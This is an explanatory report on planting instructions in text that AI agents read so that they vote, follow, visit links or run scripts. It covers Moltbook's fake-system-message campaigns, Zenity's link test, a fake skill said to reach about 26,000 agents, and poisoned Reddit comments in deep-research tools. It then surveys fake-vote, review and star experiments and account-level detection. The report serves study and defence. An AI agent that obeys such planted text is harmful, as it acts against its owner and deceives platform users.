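So it is fairly safe to conclude that site owners are not openly planting requests for follows across the public web. We still know almost as little as before about whether anyone is planting them in the comments of a large social platform. Researchers have been able to study Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, much more closely, and they did find requests for engagement there.

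## Live agent networks: the Moltbook studies

On Moltbook, people planted thousands of requests for upvotes and follows where agents would read them. Researchers counted the requests, but no one measured how many agents complied. The best evidence that an outsider could direct agents there comes from a field test that asked them to visit a web page instead of vote, and drew visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses in under a week.

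### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It looks like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic boards, but only AI agents are supposed to write on it. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, the program used in *The Like Trap*. OpenClaw runs continuously on its owner's computer and can use the files and accounts the owner connects to it.

An owner connects an agent to Moltbook by installing a skill, a set of written instructions that the agent loads and follows. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then registers with a single request to the site, and the owner confirms by email and with a post on X. After that, the agent doesn't need a browser. It upvotes a post by sending Moltbook's server one short request with its API key, a string of characters that identifies its account.

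The skill also instructs the agent to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a timer in OpenClaw that regularly wakes the agent to work through a list of tasks. At each check, the agent downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them. It reads the feed and may comment or post. Moltbook originally asked for a check every few hours, but changed this to every 30 minutes on 5 February.

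This routine exposes agents to far more strangers' text than ordinary browsing would. If agents read the newest posts every 30 minutes and their checks are spread evenly, a post that stays on the first page for one minute reaches one agent in 30, and one that stays for ten minutes reaches a third of them. The earlier model of a shop's followers assumed an exposure of one in 1,000. The owner is also usually busy elsewhere when the heartbeat runs, so the agent may have nobody to ask before it votes.

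Moltbook can change what all these agents do by editing one instruction file. Zerhoudi's team compared archived copies of the instructions with the agents' behaviour before and after each change. Around 1 March, Moltbook told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and the number of posts per day fell by 48 per cent. In the same revision, it told them to upvote anything they genuinely enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. This is weak evidence because it includes only four days of data after the change, but it suggests that agents don't upvote freely even when the site encourages them to. An order to upvote one particular post leaves less to the agent's judgement and might work better.

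Meta had bought Moltbook by March 2026 and put it in its Superintelligence Labs division, according to BriefGlance's *AI's Shadow Network*. Moltbook was still well known enough in October for a new competitor to present itself as an alternative to "Moltbook (Meta)", according to ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026). Garcia's *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), last revised that month, analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Those are running totals, so they don't show how busy the site is now. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times by early March had already become inactive.

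### Requests for votes and follows

The requests began within days of the launch. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report*, collected 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found instructions aimed at agent readers in 506 of them, or 2.6 per cent. On the public web, Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight pages in a million. The rate on Moltbook was roughly 3,000 times higher, too large a gap for differences in method to explain much of it. This suggests that people plant text for agents where they know agents will read it.

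One account, thehackerman, wrote 60 of the 506 posts, and 59 of those were duplicates. The posts used a fake system message to ask any agent reading it to upvote the post and follow a second account, Hackerclaw. They included the server requests for doing both, in the format that Moltbook accepts. Another account posted comments containing ready-made commands for following it, and told agents that any hesitation they felt was only their training.

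In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs found many more of these posts among 228,684 published up to 13 February. On 31 January, the accounts thehackerman and Hackerclaw published 5,295 posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma" (karma is an account's running score on Moltbook), 4,999 of them within a single minute. The two accounts published another 1,884 posts with the fake system message and its requests for upvotes and follows, including 1,018 in a single minute.

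10a Labs suspects that one person controlled both accounts. If so, that person wrote about 3 per cent of all the posts in the set. 10a Labs classified 18.28 per cent of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and these two campaigns make up about a sixth of that total. Most of the rest is in the manipulative category, which 10a Labs warns may be too broad. The 18.28 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people were trying to collect votes. In early February, after the flood, Moltbook introduced a test to keep out automated posting, but 10a Labs says people can get around it.

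None of this shows that any agent obeyed. 10a Labs says it measured exposure, not what agents did afterwards, and Riegler and Gautam write only that an agent could carry out the requests. They also describe Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, most of which had never posted, as a possible "dormant botnet" that planted text could activate. But a post on Moltbook can't activate an agent that isn't reading the site, so the accounts that had never posted are probably the least useful to an attacker.

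*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents obey malicious posts. It classifies the replies to posts it treats as attacks. The agent went along with the post in 4.9 per cent of replies, issued a warning or report in 7.5 per cent, and discussed the post as philosophy in 17 per cent. These figures cover only written replies, so an agent that silently upvoted would not be counted, and one that replied enthusiastically may have taken no other action.

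Agents also warned one another in a case described in Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*. A post drew attention by claiming from the start that it was already popular. Some agents seemed to believe this, while others commented that the poster was farming karma and explained why the trick worked. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, did not check how many upvotes the claim had produced.

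### Zenity's field test

Zenity then tried to direct other people's agents itself. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a campaign of posts that linked to a website Zenity controlled. The site was harmless but recorded each visitor's IP address.

Getting a post seen was the hardest part. Some posts had stayed at the top of Moltbook's "hot" feed for over 17 days, and Zenity estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to join them. The alternative was the feed of newest posts, where cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds. An ordinary post dropped out of the newest 15 in less than a minute, although Zenity elsewhere says the useful window is five to ten minutes.

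Zenity's first post, written by hand in the style of a prompt injection, got five upvotes, a few comments and some visits to the site. When the team posted it again, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours for duplication. A reworded version got no upvotes or comments. With only one success and one failure, the team couldn't tell whether the wording or the timing explained the different results.

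So the team moved the experiment to a lab. They saved copies of Moltbook's list of new posts, replaced one post in each copy with a draft of their own, and set up test agents to read the copies as if they were the live site. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The team recorded whether the agents ignored each draft, upvoted it, commented on it or followed its link.

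The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections. They skipped, and sometimes downvoted, posts that looked like spam or pushed hard for engagement. Posts in languages other than English also did worse. The agents responded much better to posts that told a story, raised an interesting question or discussed how agents are configured. Zenity doesn't give the rates, so the size of these differences is unclear.

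This evidence suggests that the "Karma for Karma" posts were a very poor way to get votes. Nobody knows which models most of the live agents used, so they may have been easier to fool than Zenity's. Only 1.5 per cent of the agent profiles in Zerhoudi's data list a model, and 89 per cent of those list Claude.

For the live campaign, Zenity wrote posts about building a network to help agents coordinate. It published them automatically from several accounts and used the same accounts to upvote them so they would look more credible. In less than a week, the site received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 different internet addresses in over 70 countries. The United States accounted for 468 of the addresses, and Germany was second with 72. Other agents also began to publish their own versions of the posts. This resembles how the Samy worm copied itself from profile to profile, but Zenity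 doesn't report that the agents' versions brought in a growing number of visitors.

The number of addresses may not match the number of agents, because several agents can share an address, one agent can use several, and some visitors may have been curious people or automated crawlers. Zenity reports over 1,000 agents in its results but "hundreds" in its conclusion. Even hundreds would be impressive for a week's work on a site where each post was visible for minutes.

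It's less clear that these agents were hijacked. Their owners had sent them to Moltbook to read posts and take part, and opening an interesting link is arguably part of that task. The case in *The Like Trap* is similarly ambiguous, because the agents freely chose to like posts that somebody had written to appeal to them. Zenity stresses that the same method could have delivered harmful instructions, but agents that open a harmless link might still refuse a harmful request on the linked page.

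Zenity's votes are more relevant to fake engagement than its visits. One example post received 19 comments and 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity's own accounts. The other 21 upvotes are well above the average of 2.4 per post in Zerhoudi's data, where more than half of posts got none. However, Zenity chose which post to show, its own votes may have attracted some of the others, and we don't know who controlled the accounts behind the 21.

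Moltbook's software also limits how many votes an attacker can keep, because an agent's second upvote on a post cancels its first. An agent that obeyed a planted request every time it read the post would leave a vote only after an odd number of readings. Repeat exposure, which added nothing in the earlier model, can therefore remove a vote the attacker had already gained, and the heartbeat repeatedly brings agents back to the same posts.

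### Did attacks win more votes?

Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts received six times the engagement of normal ones, with an average score of 309.3 against 51.3. This is weak evidence that agents reward the people trying to manipulate them, because a few enormous scores greatly raise the average, and those scores can't be counts of persuaded agents.

The study covers 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from Moltbook's first nine days. The team used pattern matching to find attacks, a broad category that includes essays urging agents to free themselves from human control. Most attack posts were therefore not requests for votes.

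The effect of the largest scores can be checked with the study's own figures. Safety-related posts were 28.7 per cent of the total and averaged 93.5, while the rest averaged 49.1, so the average for all posts was

0.287 × 93.5 + 0.713 × 49.1 ≈ 61.8.

If attack posts averaged 309.3 and normal ones 51.3, the share of attack posts f must satisfy

309.3f + 51.3(1 − f) ≈ 61.8,

which gives about 4.1 per cent, or roughly 5,600 posts. Together they would have about 1.7 million points. But the study labels the four highest-scoring posts on the site as social engineering attacks, and those four alone have 2.77 million. The average for attack posts can't have included all of them. If it included the top two, the other attack posts averaged about 50, almost the same as normal posts. The study gives no medians, which would have settled the matter.

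The top post's score was 730,718, or about 27 votes for every agent in the study. Some voters might have been registered agents that never posted. But even if all 1.5 million registered agents were real, nearly half would have had to upvote that post, and no more than 10,037 agents were active on any one day.

A flaw in Moltbook's voting system may be a simpler explanation for the top scores. A post called "The Scoreboard is Fake", which Zhang and colleagues quote as an example of an attack, described the flaw and included working code. If an agent sent many votes for the same post at once, the server could count several of them before it registered that the agent had already voted. Nobody has shown that this flaw produced the top scores, but it means that a post could get a huge score without many voters.

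The accounts that wrote the top posts also look suspicious. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) identified four accounts that wrote 32.4 per cent of all comments on the site, nearly all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that one script ran all four. Three of these accounts each wrote one of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang's study. Someone who automated tens of thousands of comments could probably have automated votes as well.

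The scores look even stranger next to later data. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts from 27 January to 9 March, a period that includes all of Zhang's nine days, and no post had more than 7,858 upvotes. The whole dataset had 3.16 million upvotes, barely more than the top four posts in Zhang's study. Moltbook may have deleted the false votes, or Zerhoudi's crawler may have missed those posts.

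Other results suggest that agents were not easy to persuade. Zhang's team found one cryptocurrency message that 136 agent names had posted 2,411 times, with an average score of 1.3. Posts about cryptocurrency scored 64 per cent lower than other posts. Exploiting the vote counter seems to have been the easiest way to get false votes on Moltbook, and an attacker who could do that had little reason to persuade agents one at a time.

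### Whose agents they were

A vote is hijacked only if the agent's owner didn't intend it. If one person runs both the account that asks for votes and the accounts that provide them, those accounts are ordinary sybils. To count hijacked agents on Moltbook, researchers would therefore need to know who ran each account, and they disagree widely about this.

Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found the site's database open to the public, with records of only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents for each. According to Li, the breach also let people post as any agent. Even without the breach, an owner can tell an agent what to post, word for word. A researcher at the security company Tenable joined by posing as a bot and found mostly spam and scams.

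Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting by measuring how much the gaps between each agent's posts varied. The measure was the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3 per cent as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

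This method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because the heartbeat fixes when an agent checks the site and not when it posts. Suppose an agent checks at regular intervals and posts with the same probability p each time, with no human involved. The average gap is then 1/p checks and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, so

CoV = √(1 − p).

An agent that posts at one in ten of its checks has a CoV of 0.95 and is classified as unclear. To be classified as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks. If it also posted more on some days than others, its CoV could easily exceed 1, and Li's method would classify its posts as human-influenced.

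Li's best evidence comes from the shutdown after the breach, when Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This fits the idea that irregular agents had attentive owners. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9 per cent over the following three days and attributes this to autonomous agents returning before human operators, which is hard to reconcile with the pattern in the first six hours.

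Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in nearly the opposite way. Of the 100 most active agents still posting in March, 99 acted at irregular intervals, but many of their actions came less than a second apart. Because no person works that fast, they attribute the pattern to scripts.

The studies also disagree about how many agents belonged to the same people. Zerhoudi's team found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents. Only eight had more than one agent, so the team concluded that there were no bot farms. But X accounts are easy to create, and 71 per cent of these had neither a profile picture nor a description. Zhang's team found signs of coordination in 13.7 per cent of agents, including 141 with numbered versions of the same name. The team also counted agents replying to their own posts as a sign of coordination, which is odd but not coordinated. Other researchers have since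 built MoltGraph, a record of Moltbook activity over time, to detect coordinated agents.

Zenity's field test is less vulnerable to this problem than the vote counts. One person can easily register a thousand accounts, but visiting a website from a thousand addresses in 70 countries is harder, and nobody had a reason to do that for a link in an obscure post. Many of the visits therefore probably came from agents with different owners, but there is no similar evidence that the 21 upvotes did.

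### The skill with 26,000 users

In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a much larger figure from a test unrelated to Moltbook, in which the security firm AIR reached about 26,000 agents with a fake skill. The skill, called brand-landingpage, was supposed to help people build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool.

To make its skill look reputable, AIR first submitted it to a collection on GitHub, where programmers share code. Users there give projects stars, which other people take as a sign of quality, and the collection already had about 36,000. Its maintainers accepted the skill within days, and the skill then appeared to have those stars too. AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who were unlikely to inspect its contents. Nobody had faked the stars, but they made the skill look more popular than it was, which helped AIR recruit the agents.

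The skill told agents to install software by following instructions on an outside website. AIR owned the site, though its address looked like Google's, and at first it showed the genuine Stitch instructions. Automated scanners examined the skill's files but not what the website might later contain. On 23 April, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) rated the skill safe and mistook the address for the vendor's own. Gen Agent Trust Hub rated the skill safe again on 2 May.

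Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the website to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which is how AIR counted the agents.

The figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR, which was launching a marketplace for vetted skills at the time. The evidence for the method is stronger. The Hacker News reported that Trail of Bits researchers had fooled several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and that criminals had been using similar tricks for months.

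If the count is roughly right, it is much stronger evidence of obedience than Zenity's, because each agent ran an outsider's program rather than just opening a link. But the owners had installed the skill themselves, and an agent gives a skill about as much authority as a request from its user. The script also seemed to be a necessary part of the setup, like the false login page in *LoginTrap*. A stranger's comment on a coffee grinder's product page would have neither advantage.

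AIR did not ask any agent to follow or upvote anything. Suppose that half of the 26,000 agents were logged in to some platform, the script made each of them follow a shop, and the platform left 80 per cent of the follows in place. The shop would gain 10,400 followers, compared with 20 in the earlier model. If the script stayed on the users' computers, the attacker could also signal all the accounts to act at once, creating a sudden trend as well as a slow rise in followers. But an attacker with that much access could also read the users' files or get into their employers' systems, and either would probably be more profitable than selling follows.

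## Field experiments: what a few false votes or reviews change

Under the earlier yield model, an attacker gets about 20 lasting actions from a million available accounts, or 2,000 if far more agents read the planted text. Whether that is enough depends on the target. In field experiments, one early vote raised the average final score of a Reddit post by 11 per cent, but a petition needed about 150 planted signatures to gain one more genuine signature. None of these experiments used hijacked agents. But people who see a vote count can't tell who cast the votes, so a hijacked vote should influence them as much as any other, provided the platform counts it.

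### How popularity feeds itself

In the process sociologists call cumulative advantage, an early lead brings more attention or approval, which adds to the lead. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a music website and 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. They could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so that the songs' popularity could develop independently in each.

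In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among participants who saw no counts. A song's success also varied from world to world. The best songs, judged by the choices of participants who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

Both effects grew when the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. That change made the counts more noticeable, but it also put the leading songs at the top of the page, where people would probably have tried them even without the counts. False votes can likewise persuade people that something is good and make it easier to find.

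The download counts in that experiment were real. Salganik and Watts faked them in a later one, *Leading the Herd Astray*, by reversing the true ranking for 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But reversing a whole chart distorts popularity much more than adding a few votes does.

### One early vote

For *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where users vote on each other's comments. They gave randomly chosen new comments a single up-vote or down-vote. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The first person to see an up-voted comment was 32 per cent more likely to up-vote it too, a figure quoted in *Meta*, a forum post about the study. Up-voted comments finished with scores 25 per cent higher on average.

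The site listed comments by time, so the extra vote could not have moved a comment up the page. The gain must have come from people's reaction to the number. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, adds in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the false vote drew more people into voting and changed the opinions they expressed.

False down-votes had no lasting effect on average, because some users added their own down-votes while others voted the comment back up, and the two reactions cancelled out.

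Reddit users did not correct false down-votes in the same way. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program that picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and randomly gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. Some votes went in immediately and others up to an hour later. The program recorded each post's score four days later, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, an up-vote raised the final score by 11.02 per cent on average and a down-vote lowered it by 5.15 per cent.

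In a parallel experiment on comments, an up-vote did not significantly raise the average score, while a down-vote cut it by 37.4 per cent. Glenski and Weninger suggest this is because Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so one down-vote may hide a comment in a long thread. Readers who never see the comment can't vote it back up. An attacker might therefore need fewer votes to bury a rival's comment than to promote their own.

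The average gain for posts is also a little misleading, because most posts ended with two points or fewer whatever the experimenters did. The extra vote mattered mainly for the few that took off, making a post 24.6 per cent more likely to reach 2,000 points. If one post in 1,000 normally gets that far (an invented figure), an attacker would have to boost about 4,000 posts to get one more past that mark. A single false vote is therefore unlikely to help someone with one post to promote, but a platform that ignored such votes could still end up with a noticeably different front page.

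### Donations, ratings and signatures

In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three collaborators looked for the same effect on four other sites. They gave money to new Kickstarter projects, rated Epinions reviews as very helpful, gave awards to productive Wikipedia editors and added a dozen signatures to Change.org petitions. In each case they chose recipients at random and compared them with others they had left alone. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the results.

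The recipients did better on all four sites, but the gain on Change.org was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore repeated the petition test with a better design. They wrote 400 similar petitions about economic inequality and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported the petition. The effect was tiny, but this time it was statistically significant, at least among people who signed only one of the petitions.

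| Site | What the researchers added | Later actions by others, without it | With it | Gain per planted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | One donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations | 1.4 |
| Epinions | One "very helpful" rating | 11.4 ratings | 14.9 ratings | 3.5 |
| Change.org, 2014 | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures | 0.05, possibly chance |
| Change.org, 2016 | 59 signatures instead of 5 | 0.47 signatures | 0.81 signatures | 0.006 |

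The Epinions result is the most relevant to hijacked agents, because a rating is free and takes one click. But the researchers rated only reviews that they thought were very helpful, so the result doesn't show that a false rating would help a bad review as much. The Kickstarter result is less relevant, because an agent that gave away its user's money would not be taking a low-stakes action. A donation may also persuade others because it costs money.

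The petition experiment measured only persuasion. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on Change.org's list of popular petitions, where more people would have seen it, so a campaign big enough to reach the list might gain more per signature. False signatures also add to a petition's total even if they persuade nobody, just as the net neutrality comments added to the comment count.

More false support did not bring proportionally more genuine support. In a second Kickstarter test, 32 per cent of projects with no planted donation later attracted a donor. The figure was 74 per cent with one planted donation and 87 per cent with four, though the difference between one and four could be due to chance. An attacker with 100 false votes might therefore do better to give one vote to each of 100 unknown items than all 100 to a single item.

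### Why timing can matter more than volume

On sites that rank new posts, a vote's value depends heavily on when it arrives. Reddit has described its ranking methods publicly, which is one reason Mehta, State and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations*, chose it for a simulation of organised voting. Reddit also used to publish its code. In that code, a post with a positive score s (up-votes minus down-votes) had a "hot" rank of

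h = log₁₀(s) + t/45,000,

where t is the time of posting in seconds, counted from a fixed date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the score to keep level with one posted 12.5 hours later.

The logarithm makes early votes count far more than late ones. A post starts with one point, from its author. Going from one point to two raises h by 0.30, the same as being posted 3.8 hours later. Going from 1,000 points to 1,001 raises h only as much as being posted about 20 seconds later.

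For an illustrative example, suppose that the visible part of a community's page has ten places, and that the tenth always belongs to a post that is five hours old. In a small community that post has 20 points, and in a large, established one it has 5,000. If S is its score and a is the age of the attacker's post in hours, the attacker's post takes tenth place when its own score exceeds

S × 10^((a − 5)/12.5).

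| Age of the attacker's post | Score needed in the small community | Score needed in the large community |
|---|---|---|
| Just posted | 8 | 2,000 |
| 5 hours | 20 | 5,000 |
| 12 hours | 73 | 18,000 |
| 24 hours | 660 | 170,000 |
| 36 hours | 6,000 | 1.5 million |

Seven quick votes would put a new post on the small community's page, but a day and a half later 5,000 would not be enough. These are not Reddit's current thresholds, because its ranking now also uses other information. Still, late votes will have less effect under any ranking that favours new posts.

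Glenski and Weninger expected an immediate vote to help a post more than a delayed one, but they found little difference. The formula also fits this result, because their longest delay was an hour, which raises the score a post needs by only about 20 per cent.

Slow votes are a serious problem for anyone using hijacked agents. At 2,000 votes a month, spread evenly, a post would gain fewer than three an hour. After five hours it would have about 15 points but need 20, and the score it needs would then rise faster than its votes. Those votes alone would never get it onto even the small community's page. They could only help a post that was already attracting genuine votes or happened to get several false ones at the start.

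Researchers have boosted Reddit threads by having fake accounts vote together. Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2018) studied both political and other threads in *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting*, while the consulting firm Thinkst tested communities of very different sizes. According to Vice's *Researchers apologize for gaming Reddit with fake accounts*, Thinkst used 50 fake accounts in a security community with about 130,000 subscribers and easily got posts onto its front page. Moderators identified only 20 of the accounts. Thinkst had less success promoting posts in a news community with 6 million subscribers, though it pushed one post down from 70 points to 30. It advised starting down-votes as early as possible, before a post gains genuine support.

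### Bought reviews on Amazon

Reviews stay useful for longer than votes on a new post, because shoppers may read them for months. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were buying five-star reviews through private Facebook groups, which averaged about 16,000 members. Members bought the product, posted the review and got a refund from the seller, sometimes with a few dollars extra. These reviewers were real customers with a history of reviews, so their accounts looked much like those a hijacked agent would use.

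The products were seldom brand new or badly rated. They had a median of 45 reviews and 4.5 stars when the researchers first saw them. After the sellers began buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and the average rating of those reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The rating gain faded within two to four weeks. Sales and Amazon search rankings were still better after more than four weeks, but sales fell once the sellers stopped buying reviews.

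Sellers might have cut prices or advertised more when they bought reviews, so the rise in sales alone is weak evidence that the reviews caused it. But Amazon deleted many reviews during one short period, and products whose sellers had bought reviews just before then did not get the usual boost. By comparing these products with the others, the researchers concluded that the fake reviews had caused a large increase in sales. Afterwards, the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products, which suggests that many buyers felt deceived.

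Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews and seems to have chosen the right ones, but it took more than 100 days on average. In the yield model, half the false actions would count as removed, even though they had already had their effect. For reviews, the speed of removal may matter as much as the share removed.

The same study works out how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review. If λ is the seller's profit margin before fees, c is Amazon's commission, τ is sales tax and F is the payment fee, all as shares of the price, the number is

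Q = (1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c).

With an 8 per cent commission, the seller of a $25 product that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 extra sales per fake review to break even. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for products that cost little to make relative to their price.

Most of that cost is the product the seller gives away. A seller who got the review from a hijacked agent would avoid that expense, so almost any extra sale would be profit. The saving would matter even more for attacks on competitors. The researchers thought fake negative reviews were unlikely in this market because a seller would have to pay full price for a rival's product to get each one. If planted text changed what an agent wrote about something its owner had already bought, the attacker would not have to buy the product, and the review could still carry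 Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label. Planted comments changed what agents wrote in many of the StakeBench runs.

### Suspected fake stars on GitHub

On GitHub, a few hundred fake stars seem to bring a short burst of attention at most. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched the site's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then disappeared, and for groups of accounts that kept starring the same projects within the same month. They found 18,617 projects that had apparently run campaigns, with a total of 3.81 million suspected fake stars, or an average of about 205 each.

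Only 78 of the projects, or 0.42 per cent, appeared in an archive of GitHub's Trending page. The archive covers five programming languages, so the true number is probably higher. Fake stars helped a project attract genuine ones for less than two months, and after that they were a liability. Seventy per cent of the software packages linked to these projects had no other packages depending on them.

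These results should discourage an honest company that wants lasting users. They are less reassuring about malware, which most of the campaigns seem to have promoted, often disguised as pirated software or game cheats. About 84 per cent of the projects were active for less than ten days, so their owners would hardly care that the effect wore off. At the peak, in July 2024, one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had run a suspected campaign, so GitHub users had good reason to be wary of high star counts.

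By January 2025, 90 per cent of the projects with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample. This supports the researchers' method, but it doesn't show how quickly GitHub acted or how many people downloaded the malware before it did.

### Planted comments in AI answers

An attacker may be able to influence AI search without any false votes. AI research tools search the web and write reports with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that for many common topics these tools repeatedly retrieve the same few pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The researchers added as few as 13 words to one such page. The tools retrieved the planted text in 57 to 76 per cent of runs on the topic, and 38 to 51 per cent of the reports cited it.

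They did this on simulated copies of the pages, to avoid misleading real people. One planted line recommended an invented restaurant in Austin, and the tool repeated the recommendation, citing the Reddit thread. According to Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, the researchers ran the full attack only on three open-source tools. For commercial products, they measured only how often each one cited user-posted content. Such content made up about 12 per cent of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's version, which would presumably be much harder to influence this way.

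Ignoring everything users post would stop the attack, but it also made the reports worse. Looking for unnatural text didn't work because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments.

This is easier for a seller than collecting votes, since one comment on the right page can reach everyone who asks a similar question. Votes might still help keep the comment visible. Long Reddit threads hide comments outside the top 200 by default, and a research tool that reads the page as displayed would miss them. The experiment placed the text directly on the page, so it didn't measure how often a real comment would stay visible for long enough.

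### Tens, thousands or millions

For ratings and follower counts, the number of existing ratings or followers matters more than when the false ones arrive. Suppose a site shows a simple average, and a product has n reviews averaging 4.2 stars. Raising the average to 4.3 takes n/7 false five-star reviews. Lowering it to 4.1 takes only n/31 false one-star reviews, because one star is much further from the average than five stars. The table applies this to two invented products and adds other illustrative targets.

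| Target | False actions needed | When they must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the rating of a product with 45 reviews by 0.1 | 2 | Before shoppers look |
| Raise the same rating by 0.1 | 7 | Before shoppers look |
| Put a new post on a small community's page | 7 to 19 | Within about five hours |
| Double the followers of a shop that has 50 | 50 | Any time |
| Lower the rating of a product with 10,000 reviews by 0.1 | About 320 | Before shoppers look |
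| Raise the same rating by 0.1 | About 1,430 | Before shoppers look |
| Put a new post on a large community's page | 2,000 to 5,000 | Within about five hours |
| Add 5 per cent to an account with 50 million followers | 2.5 million | Any time |

Twenty lasting actions, the yield model's starting estimate, could therefore matter to a new shop or a product with few reviews. Two thousand could move the rating of a well-established product, if the attacker could get that many agents to write reviews. Making a difference to a celebrity's follower count would take far more exposure than anything in the model.

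An attacker can also split fake follows among many targets. Two thousand follows could give 100 small shops 20 followers each. Someone selling follows would probably prefer the small shops, because each would see a difference and could be a separate customer.

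## Detection studies: finding hijacked actions among genuine ones

A hijacked follow comes from a real person's account, usually on that person's own device and in a session they opened. Most detection methods look for something wrong with the account, its device or its activity, so they may miss it. The best evidence is likely to come from the account being followed, such as a shop that gains an unusual set of followers. A platform can discount those followers without determining whether each person meant to follow the shop, which it usually can't know.

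### Judging one account at a time

Many bot detectors score each account separately. One common kind measures how many of an account's friend requests people accept, how often its messages contain links and how similar those messages are. This works on accounts created to send spam, because they send little else. In an account with years of ordinary use, a few bad messages barely change these measurements.

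In *COMPA* (2013), Egele, Stringhini and colleagues ran a detector of this kind on 94,272 Twitter accounts that their own method had identified as compromised. It flagged 152 of them (0.16 per cent). Attackers had actually compromised 100 of those 152, and the detector caught those accounts because their owners had posted little before the compromise.

COMPA compares each new message with the account's past messages. It uses seven features: the hour, the application that sent the message, the language, the topic, the sites it links to, the people it addresses and whether they belong to the same local network. Each feature gets a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly unusual). For example, if a user has written 12 messages in English and 9 in German, another message in English scores 0 for language and one in Russian scores 1. A message in German scores 1 − 9/21, or about 0.57, because German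 is the less common of the user's two languages. COMPA then adds up the scores, giving more weight to the features that best separated malicious messages from ordinary ones in a training set.

One odd message is weak evidence, because people change their habits. When the team built profiles for 64,368 randomly chosen users, 4 per cent of the users' latest tweets broke their usual pattern, and a manual check of most of these tweets found nothing malicious. COMPA therefore flags an account only when similar messages from other accounts also break their owners' patterns. Two messages count as similar if they share four consecutive words or a link. In a group of n similar messages, the share that must be out of character is

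max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005n),

which is 77 per cent for 10 messages and falls to 10 per cent for 144 or more. Over three months in 2011, COMPA identified 343,229 Twitter accounts as compromised by comparing the text of messages. About 3.6 per cent of these were mistakes.

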